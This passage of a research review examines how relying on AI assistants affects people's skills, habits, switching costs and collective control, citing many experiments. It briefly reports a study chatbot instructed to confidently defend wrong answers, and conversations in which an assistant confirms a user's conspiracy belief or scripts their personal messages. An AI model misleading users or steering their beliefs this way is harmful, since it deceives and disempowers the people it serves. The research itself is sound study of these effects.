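| Discouragement | Long project, alone | Uses AI for the short project and learns nothing | Impatience |
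| Reversal | Long project, alone | Does the short project alone | Patience |
| Encouragement | Long project, alone, without ever becoming skilled | Works alone and becomes skilled | Patience |

With the numbers above, a researcher whose discount factor is below 0.74 skips the learning. If the self-control constant rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the researcher is discouraged instead, because the short project with AI is then worth 0.8 and the long one 0.752.

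Encouragement is the surprising case, because AI can increase learning and still leave the researcher worse off. Becoming skilled makes quick payoffs more certain, and therefore more tempting. Suppose the long project is worth 5 and the self-control constant is 5.5. For a skilled researcher, the long project has a net value of 5 − 5.5 = −0.5, so they would do short projects forever, for 1 per period. An unskilled researcher without AI has only a 0.4 chance of a quick payoff to resist, so the long project has a net value of 0.4 × 5 − 5.5 × 0.4² = 1.12, and staying unskilled is better. AI puts a quick payoff of 0.8 within reach, and the best an unskilled researcher can then get is 0.8. If the discount factor is above about 0.86, the researcher now prefers to become skilled and earn 1, which is less than the 1.12 they had without AI.

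Encouragement depends on the odd assumption that people can practise a skill and choose not to acquire it. Reversal depends on the self-control cost rising faster than the temptation. If the cost were 0.6 times the payoff forgone, the short project would beat the long one by 0.04 with or without AI, so AI could never reverse their order. Squaring the cost is a reasonable guess, since resisting a large temptation may well be more than twice as hard as resisting one half as large, but Fudenberg and Levine have no data on AI users to support it. They also assume that skilled people do better without AI, which excludes experts who use it every day.

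An assistant could plausibly make people worse off even when they don't use it, and researchers could test this. They could give some people an assistant and others none, then see whether those who have one but don't use it choose quicker and easier tasks than people without one. Present bias alone wouldn't predict that difference.

### Accepting the wrong answer

Fudenberg and Levine cite experiments from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) on "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve seven short puzzles whose obvious answers were wrong. Most could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and confidently defend the obvious wrong answer to others.

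In the first experiment, people with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time.

| Condition | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of what it told them was false. Their confidence did not clearly fall as the number of wrong answers rose. This matters because the naive user would need some sign that the assistant was failing in order to cut back.

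It is much less clear that these people lacked self-control. Chatbots usually get short puzzles right, and nobody had told the participants that this one would mislead them. Following it was also a reasonable policy, because with right and wrong answers equally common, the figures in the table average about 51% correct, which is better than people managed alone. If they had behaved the same way throughout, the chatbot would have helped them on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. To show a self-control problem, Shaw and Nave would need evidence that people wished they had checked more, such as a willingness to pay for something that made them check.

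The third experiment comes closest to testing this. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% among the others. So people can check more when they have a reason to, as expected if effort is part of the problem. But the feedback also showed them repeatedly that the chatbot made mistakes, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from trying harder and how much from trusting it less.

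## Do people lose skills when they delegate to AI?

People who have used AI for a task often do worse at it afterwards without AI. Most of the experiments that show this lasted between ten minutes and a few weeks and involved people who were still learning. There is less evidence that experienced people lose skills they already had, and in a three-month randomised trial of patent lawyers, the experienced ones got better.

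Delegating to AI can hurt people's unaided performance in several ways. They may never learn a skill because AI does the practice for them, which Ke and colleagues call never-skilling in a 2026 paper on medical education. They may lose a skill they once had. Or they may keep the skill but make less effort after getting used to help. The habit models combine these effects into one quantity, s, but the differences matter if the AI becomes unavailable. Someone who has only stopped trying could be back to normal the next day, while someone who never learned the skill would still have to learn it.

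### Failing to learn

Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Over four maths sessions, some students practised with a plain version of GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Each session ended with an exam that everyone took without help. The plain version raised practice grades by 48% but lowered exam grades by 17% (reported in Yao, *When the Scaffold Stays On*, 2026). The tutor version also raised practice grades but did not lower exam grades.

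Students who used the tutor version had better practice grades but did only about as well on the exam as students who had no AI, so the better grades were not a sign that they had learned more. The tutor version is still encouraging, and people often cite it as a solution.

Adults who already know a field can fail to learn in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that none had used before. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need for checking an AI's work. The AI group finished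 only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Both experiments are known for the figure of 17%, but it is calculated differently in each. In the maths experiment, students who had used AI got grades 17% lower than those of students who hadn't. In the programming experiment, the AI group scored 17 percentage points lower, which is about a quarter of the score of the group without AI.

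Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted them by how they used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
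| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The other twelve averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. These groups are small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may already have been more eager to learn.

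The assistant's design also seems to matter. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people learned about 0.56 standard deviations more in the short run from a purpose-built learning system than from a plain assistant. That comparison can't show whether either group learned more than they would have without AI.

These tests all came soon after the practice, but Barcaui's randomised trial with undergraduates, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), included a later test. According to Caosun and Aral, students who had used ChatGPT for their coursework remembered significantly less after 45 days than those who hadn't.

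Yao covers a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025, using the records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT came out, users whose signs of AI use were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. Among people who had reached elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. Recent entrants to one of these contests scored somewhat higher if their practice had shifted further towards these signs of AI use.

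Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI admit people who use it to practise and exclude those who use it instead of practising. That is plausible, but programmers who are improving will also solve more problems at the first attempt, so the apparent traces of AI use could partly reflect skill, particularly among the best competitors. Codeforces ratings are also relative, so they would not show a loss of skill that affected everyone equally.

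### Losing a skill already held

The most cited evidence of skill loss among experts comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI.

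A fall of about a fifth in three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study had no comparison group of centres that never got the tool, so other changes over those months could explain the fall. The patients before and after were different people, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the tool arrived. Hurried or tired doctors may find fewer growths. Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors might have been looking less carefully rather than losing skill.

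According to Caosun and Aral, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists for a year and found that productivity rose at first but the specialists' expert judgement gradually dulled, an effect they call "intuition rust". *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) also cites the study as evidence that expertise erodes. A year is long enough to be informative about habits at work, but neither account quantifies the decline, so neither provides a rate of loss for the models.

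Pilots have worked with automation for far longer than most people have worked with AI. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft by hand and read their instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks. This suggests that staying mentally involved may protect some skills even when a machine does the work.

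Evidence on satellite navigation is weaker but covers a similar kind of thinking. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years later, those who had used GPS more since the first test showed a steeper decline. The follow-up group was too small to settle much, and its members chose for themselves how much to use GPS.

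With these older tools, operators could also fail to catch errors even when they kept the skills to do so. Caosun and Aral point to decades of research on aviation and medical monitoring in which operators followed wrong automated advice and missed problems that the system did not flag. Neither experience nor training reliably prevented these mistakes.

### Trying less hard

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether brief AI help makes people give up more easily. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each. People in the AI group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and could get a correct answer just by asking. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants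 could skip any problem without penalty.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The second experiment is the most trustworthy of the three. In the first, Liu and colleagues dropped people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could avoid this by copying the assistant's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers used those results to decide whom to drop.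 The gap between the groups in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

AI help lowered later performance in all three experiments, but the evidence that it reduces persistence is weaker. Skipping cannot explain the whole drop in performance, because in each experiment the difference in skipping was only about half the difference in problems solved. Even if the AI group had solved every extra problem they skipped, they would still have done worse. They had probably also learned less from the earlier problems.

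At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. This matches the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, but again people chose how to use the AI. The few who said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, which suggests that the groups differed in ability or motivation from the start.

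It is also unclear how far these results apply outside the experiments. Participants earned the same whether or not they solved anything, so those who had just lost the assistant had little reason to keep trying. Someone whose job depends on the answer might behave differently. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, and note that the effect might fade within hours or days.

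If the effect lasts, it would matter for the habit models even where people keep their skills. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. Working alone then feels harder, which makes delegating more attractive, and delegating makes working alone feel harder still. A buyer who is able to compare two quotes could still form a habit of asking the assistant, because half an hour of comparing has come to feel too long.

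People also put in less effort while AI is still available, sometimes for good reason. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) found that AI gave professional illustrators quick early gains but made further work on a picture less worthwhile, and many accepted a worse final result to save time. Stopping early is sensible if an extra hour adds little, but it also removes an hour of practice. Dell'Acqua (2022), cited by Yao, found that recruiters with a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving.

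### When people get better by using AI

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against general deskilling. It reports a randomized trial in which some patent lawyers had an AI drafting tool for three months and others did not. The trial began with 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, and 91 completed it, according to *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026). Other attorneys scored the work without knowing who had used AI.

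Lawyers using the AI tool wrote drafts that scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90. A gain of that size would lift a typical lawyer above about 63% to 65% of those without AI. At the end of the trial, all the lawyers reviewed a patent application without AI. Among those with at least seven years of experience, lawyers who had been using the tool scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but they had more strong results and more weak ones. *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Autor and Rodchenko's summary for Google Research, describes the seniors as showing stronger judgement.

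This result is hard to reconcile with models in which using AI always reduces skill. Huang and Vishnoi's extension does let people learn from an AI's work, but only up to the AI's level. The split among juniors looks closer to the models' prediction that a beginner who delegates too early never becomes good enough to stop. But only 24 juniors took the unaided test, and 7 of them were in the group without AI, so a few unusual scores could have produced it.

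The trial has other limitations. Nearly a third of the lawyers dropped out, and they may have differed from those who stayed. Google funded the trial and supplied the tool, and the participating firms did patent work for the company. Three months is also short compared with a legal career. Even so, this is a randomised trial of professionals doing realistic work, so it is better evidence of how AI affects experts than the before-and-after comparison in colonoscopy.

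A second legal study also found gains, though perhaps not in skill. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, four of the school's professors gave about 100 law students a series of linked tasks. Some students used AI to combine the source materials and improved that part of their work by 50% to 70%. When all the students then had to analyse a client's problem without AI, the earlier AI users still did better. The professors suggest that AI had given them a stronger foundation. But that foundation might only be a better summary of the materials for this case, which would not help with the next client.

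Call-centre workers also seem to have kept some of their gains. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond looked at periods when an AI assistant stopped working. Yao reports that workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they got it. That improvement may have come partly from the assistant's suggestions and partly from ordinary experience on the job.

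A 2023 study by Gaessler and Piezunka, which Yao cites, found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced a human opponent, so the players still had to find their own moves.

Chess players and the programmers who asked for explanations used AI but kept doing the difficult part themselves, so in the models' terms they delegated little. The senior lawyers may also have kept most of the judgement to themselves while delegating much of the typing, although the trial's results do not establish this.

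### What the models need and studies rarely measure

Caosun and Aral's model needs a rate, k, at which skill moves towards the level that a person's remaining practice can support. To estimate it, researchers would have to test the same people several times over months. The colonoscopy study, even if we take it at face value, provides only two measurements, which aren't enough to estimate k.

The new calculations below use three assumptions: lost skill caused the whole fall, the detection rate is proportional to skill, and 22.4% is the level after exactly three months. They give three versions of Caosun and Aral's model that fit these figures equally well.

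| Share of the skill delegated | Time to cover half of the remaining fall | Detection rate after six months | Detection rate in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 5 weeks | 21.5% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 4 months | 18.9% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 9 months | 17.7% | 0% |

In the first case, the doctors have already lost almost all the skill they will lose, while in the last they have barely started to lose it. A third measurement at six months would help distinguish these cases, but the true share is hard to judge from the outside. The tool only points out possible growths, and the doctor still has to examine the patient and decide what to do.

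How quickly people regain lost skills matters just as much. Caosun and Aral use the same rate for learning and forgetting. They report that their main results hold if the two rates differ, but the difference determines how long a person would stay dependent after trying to stop. None of the studies above took AI away from regular users and then tested them repeatedly as they went back to working alone. Barcaui's 45-day follow-up comes closest in length, but it measured how much students remembered, not how quickly they could relearn.

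It is also unclear whether judgement fades in the same way as a narrow skill. The pilots lost track of their position more readily than they lost the ability to fly by hand. The cancer specialists' judgement reportedly dulled, but the senior lawyers' judgement improved. A model with a single skill variable s cannot represent someone who gets better at one part of a job while getting worse at another.

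Better measurement is difficult partly because some people who are supposed to work without AI use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants in the no-AI group used AI. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. This cheating makes the two groups more alike, so a study will tend to understate the effect of AI if researchers don't catch it.

Companies can see what millions of people ask an AI assistant, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data do not reveal whether anyone is gaining or losing skill. Surveys are not much better, because people can misjudge their own abilities. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) took the answers of more than 700 lawyers as a sign that AI was not eroding skills. Autor warned young professionals about an "illusion of competence" in an interview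 with Lichtenberg (2026) for *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

AI researchers have also paid the subject little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling. Much of the evidence comes instead from medicine, education and economics, where researchers usually test one task that matters in their field.

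Tests involving fractions, polyps and patent claims measure skills quite different from the ability to run one's own affairs. Researchers could give a buyer two quotes and check whether the buyer picks the better one. It would be harder to test whether the buyer would notice that the firm did not need the product, or would question an assistant that always recommended the same supplier. People could lose that kind of judgement and still score well on every test described here.

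## Does using AI create a habit, and how hard is it to stop or switch?

No published study has estimated how much using AI now increases the same person's later use. The closest thing to a test kept ChatGPT users off AI for two weeks, and its results were inconclusive. Switching assistants looks fairly easy for most people, but going back to working without AI could be much harder, and competition between providers does little to make that easier.

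### What would count as a habit

Suppose a buyer with a habit delegates 14 tasks a week to an AI assistant, plus 0.3 for every task delegated the week before. The buyer settles at 20 tasks a week. If the firm blocks the assistant for one week and then restores it, the buyer will delegate 14 tasks in the first week back, 18.2 in the second and about 19.5 in the third. Without a habit, the buyer would return to 20 immediately. The 0.3 is the habit parameter, which nobody has estimated for AI.

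AI use can also stay high or rise because of the user's job, practice with the tool, improvements in the tool, or a growing need for what it helps the user do. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have an AI agent compile a price list because they want the purchase that follows, not because they enjoy watching it work. Buyers with more purchases to make will therefore delegate more, whether or not they have formed a habit.

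Researchers can rule these explanations out by randomly varying people's past use, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media. Reducing use works better than increasing it, because an extra month of AI also makes people better at using it, while two weeks without it is unlikely to make them forget how. A pause can still teach people that they manage fine without AI, which would lower their later use even if they had no habit.

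### Rising use proves little

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used records of web browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households. The share of households that had ever opened ChatGPT rose from 9.3% in late 2023 to 16.3% a year later. ChatGPT's share of all browsing time rose faster, from 0.14% to 0.40%. If households that had tried ChatGPT browsed about as much as others, the share of their browsing time they spent on it rose from roughly 1.5% to 2.5%.

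Either habit or improvements to ChatGPT could explain this increase. Blank and colleagues also found that households were more likely to adopt ChatGPT if, in 2021, before it existed, they had spent more time on sites for things a chatbot can do, such as looking up information. Some of the difference between users and non-users therefore existed before anyone could have formed a habit of using it.

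OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* attributes the rising activity of existing users to improved models and newly discovered uses. In the field experiment reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Alibaba gave customer-service staff an AI assistant. They also used it more as the weeks passed, although their access stayed the same, and they increasingly followed its suggestions in full. The researchers thought growing familiarity could explain the increase.

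*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen scientists received AI-generated feedback on their work. Researchers then checked the abstracts of the scientists' later papers for signs of AI writing. Among scientists who had barely used AI before, those who got the feedback were more likely to show such signs within a year. Differences in taste cannot explain this, because the feedback was randomly assigned. But one demonstration of useful feedback could persuade a scientist to adopt a tool without creating a habit.

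### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned about half to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and people earned $80 for lasting the full two weeks.

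Two weeks after the block ended, the people who had gone without AI for longer reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the others did, which is consistent with a fading habit. The evidence was less clear among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, with no significant difference between the groups in messages sent or time spent.

The records are too imprecise to rule out a habit. For time spent, the reported p-value of 0.80 implies a margin of error nearly eight times the estimated effect, so the true effect could be a large fall, a large rise or nothing. On the other hand, people who have just spent two weeks trying to avoid AI may want to believe that they now use it less.

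Another result suggests that they learned something, perhaps that they could cope. At the follow-up, they felt more competent and more in charge of their lives than the control group, though neither difference had been significant when the block ended.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the people likely to find it hardest to stop using AI. Every participant had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who couldn't do their job without it would presumably have refused. Even so, about a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group broke the rules.

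### Wanting it more and liking it less

If people use AI more because it has improved or because they have found new uses for it, they should also like it more. A gap between wanting to use AI and liking it would be harder to explain without a habit.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment on AI companionship in which participants talked repeatedly with an AI tuned either to seek a relationship or to avoid one. Over time, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got the relationship-seeking version instead of the other.

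A smaller study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), followed 114 people for over a year. Their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9, still near the bottom of a scale from 5 to 20, while their motivation to use it fell and they felt less positive about it. The study had no comparison group. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that among people assigned to have daily personal conversations with AI, preference for turning to AI for emotional support rose by 11.6% and preference for turning to humans fell by 10.3%.

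All three results are changes in what people said they wanted or felt. They are still some of the better evidence for an AI habit, but two of them concern companionship and emotional support. Nobody has shown the same gap for people who ask an assistant to compare quotes.

Surveys of dependence cover practical use better but are harder to interpret. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) measured practical and emotional dependence separately. People who used AI several times a day scored higher on practical dependence than those who used it less than daily, but no higher on emotional dependence. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), software engineers often reported thinking about AI and planning to use it more, but they mostly linked their dependence to getting routine work done efficiently,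 as users of any good tool could.

Some of the reasoning is also circular. The young adults interviewed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) named constant use and delegation among the things that make someone dependent. If people define dependence partly as heavy use, then we should expect dependent people to use AI heavily.

In a survey of 299 employees at UK organisations that had formally introduced AI tools, daily users reported most strongly that they deferred to AI, felt confident after only a brief review of its work, and found it difficult to do tasks alone. But the survey ran only once and relied on self-reports, without testing anyone's work. People who already found their tasks difficult may have been more likely to turn to AI every day.

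### Reliance in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 rather than relying on self-reports. After checking Claude's ratings against human ones, they had it rate each relevant conversation.

A conversation seldom reveals what a person values or does next, so the researchers mainly measured its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief in a government plot, decide for the user who is right or wrong, or script what the user says to a partner.

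| Finding | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any form, in relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in health or in society and culture | about 5% each |
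| The same, in software development | under 1% |

At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% is 76,000 conversations. The rates of actual harm are probably underestimates, since a person who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

Sharma and colleagues also rated how much people seemed to rely on Claude to function. In one severe pattern, users asked for guidance before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the users with moderate or severe reliance seemed to have no working support from other people. Greater reliance went with greater potential for disempowerment. But the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether relying on Claude one week made someone rely on it more the next.

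Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially after May 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase. A change in who leaves ratings might explain it. For example, as Claude gets better at basic tasks, fewer people will rate a conversation just to complain that it failed, so personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

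Users gave such conversations above-average approval overall, but not in every case where harm seems to have occurred. Users who had acted against their own values gave far fewer thumbs-up than average, often because they already regretted a message they had sent. Users who had adopted a distorted belief still gave more than average. A person who believes something false has no reason to feel badly served by the AI or to use it less.

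### Is it an addiction?

The economists Becker and Murphy define addiction broadly enough to include harmless habits, whereas clinicians also require harm. In *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a behavioural addiction as repeated behaviour that causes significant distress or impairment, persists over time and does not stop by choice.

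A buyer who asks an assistant about every quote because it worked well last time could be addicted in the economists' sense and still be healthy. Sun and colleagues argue that relying on AI for tasks is not in itself a disorder. The main American manual of mental disorders does not list heavy smartphone reliance either, and no recognised addiction consists only of depending on something useful. Sun and colleagues take emotional reliance more seriously, and prefer the term "problematic use" because it doesn't assume a diagnosis.

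They also criticise earlier questionnaires on AI addiction, because most of the designers assumed that the addiction existed. They tested their own questionnaire on almost 3,000 people in China and the United States, and put problematic use at 5% to 10%. They conclude that it resembles the kind of gaming disorder in which people play to escape distress. But they based the questionnaire on the criteria for gaming disorder, so some resemblance was likely from the start.

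Chalkidis and Søgaard use the word "addiction" for attachment to AI and dependence on it, which they consider a neglected risk. They found only two papers on it at leading AI conferences over four years. Calling it addiction also affects who gets the blame. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) draws a parallel with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking was addictive, publicly denied it and eventually paid large sums after long court cases.

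Sun and colleagues make the stronger argument about diagnosis, but that argument has little bearing on control. People could delegate most of their decisions and lose the ability to make them without meeting any clinical criterion.

### Changing provider

A person unhappy with an AI assistant can switch to another or go back to working without AI. The economics of switching costs is mostly about changing providers. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) takes the theory from Paul Klemperer and Joseph Farrell, who showed how these costs weaken competition and entrench established firms.

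Suppose two equally good assistants each cost $10 a month to run, and switching between them takes time and trouble that a user values at $60. A customer who thinks a year ahead will stay until the price passes $15 a month, when the extra charge over the year exceeds $60. Both companies know this, so they may offer up to $60 in discounts to sign the customer up, and someone who shops around at the start can end up no worse off. A new company has a harder time, because it has to be $60 a year better than the old one to attract customers.

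A company can also take advantage of its customers by making the product worse. In a choice experiment, Zou found that Americans who use AI would pay $6.46 a month, or about $78 a year, to avoid sponsored answers. If leaving cost them more than that, a provider could start recommending suppliers that paid it to do so, and most customers would stay. Buyers who relied on those recommendations would lose some control over their choices without losing any skill.

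Zou surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Google's Gemini for 25%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% preferred different assistants for different kinds of task. When users rated their reasons for staying with their main assistant, habit averaged at least 3.3 out of 5 for each leading assistant. The survey does not establish how much of this loyalty comes from habit rather than a good match between the tool and the task.

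*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people, found that only 17.6% used a single assistant and interpreted this as a sign of low switching costs. That seems broadly right for now, though trying a second assistant is easier than abandoning the first.

Memory could make it harder to switch assistants. Assistants increasingly store what they learn about a user, and *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes how someone who switches has to teach the new assistant their preferences from scratch. *The Memory Wars* (2025) goes further and calls memory the most potent form of lock-in yet created. This is a prediction about memory's future effects, and it is hard to reconcile with how many people already use several assistants.

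AI may also make switching easier. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will do the work of switching, such as converting data and testing connections to other software. Users would then be locked in only by history that a company won't let them export, or by business partners who refuse to move. Easier exports should make stored memory less of a barrier to switching, though *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether lower switching costs always make markets more competitive.

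An agent that orders supplies has to work inside the user's accounts with shops and banks, and those companies can block it. A buyer could move years of chat history to a new assistant and still find that the main supplier's website won't let it place an order. In the model in *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), once a user and an agent's maker have built their routines around a platform, its owner can threaten to shut the agent out and demand a share of the gains. If the user and the maker expect this, they will invest less to begin with.

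### Going back to unaided work

None of this evidence shows how hard it is to stop using AI altogether. To stop, a person needs the skill to do the work without AI and a job that leaves time for it.

Caosun and Aral's model shows how much the two costs can differ. In their example of customer service scripting, with the numbers used earlier (A = 1.1, g = 0.15, b = S̄ = 1, k = 0.3 and r = 0.1), the worker delegates everything, eventually has no unaided skill, and produces 0.95 units a year. The comparison below is a new calculation.

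| Choice | Cost in discounted output |
| --- | --- |
| Move to an equally good assistant, losing a week's work | 0.02 |
| Give up AI, if half of the lost skill returns in six months | 0.17 |
| Give up AI, if half of the lost skill returns in 2.3 years (k = 0.3) | 2.00 |

With the slower relearning, a worker loses about a hundred times as much by giving up AI as by changing provider. The worker would produce only about 0.14 units in the first year without AI and would need ten years to get back to 0.95. With the faster relearning, the loss is still about nine times as large. The gap therefore depends heavily on how quickly skills return, which hardly anyone has measured. Even a person who has kept the skill may find the first days discouraging, if the drop in effort that Liu and colleagues saw just after removing an assistant also occurs at work.

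Workplace targets that assume AI use can prevent even a fully skilled worker from going back to working without it, and only the employer can change those targets. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in working hours among people who gave up AI for two weeks, which is mildly encouraging. But they did not measure how much work people got done, and an employer may be more willing to tolerate slower work for two weeks than for a year.

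People who stop using AI can get help from other people instead. Some participants in Zhao et al.'s study asked family, friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. This makes stopping easier, as long as the people they ask can still do the task themselves.

Easy switching between providers can make it harder to stop using AI, because competition keeps prices down and cheaper AI is worth using for more tasks. The buyer in the earlier example delegated 12.5% of the work and kept a long-run skill of 0.875. If lower prices raised the net value of AI from A = 1 to A = 1.1, the buyer would delegate 17.5%, and skill would settle at 0.825. The buyer would then have more to relearn before working without an assistant, even after switching assistants every month.

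## How could sensible private choices add up to a collective loss of control?

In an earlier example, a buyer who planned ahead ended up with 1.6% less output than without AI. If a million buyers did the same, each would be 1.6% less productive. Each would have judged the early gains worth it, and nobody else would be worse off. Weak self-control would make the losses larger and cause more regret, but the losses would still be private. Habits of delegation produce a collective harm only if they also create externalities, meaning that one person's delegation harms other people.

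According to a well-known theorem in economics, if everything people care about has a price and no choice affects a bystander, then no change to a competitive market's outcome can help one person without hurting another. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) extends the theorem to economies where AI systems act for people. It still holds if prices or rules account for how delegation affects people's autonomy. Anyone arguing that sensible delegation leads to collective harm therefore has to identify a harmful effect that prices and rules don't account for.

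### Shared knowledge

A buyer who compares two quotes learns what their own firm needs, which is of little use to anyone else, but also learns how suppliers behave, which could help every other buyer. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model (*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, 2026), people who make an effort to understand their own circumstances also add to everyone's general knowledge. When AI advises them on those circumstances, they make less effort and add less to general knowledge.

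A simplified version of the model is

payoff = P(X) × P(0.5 + e + q) − cost of effort

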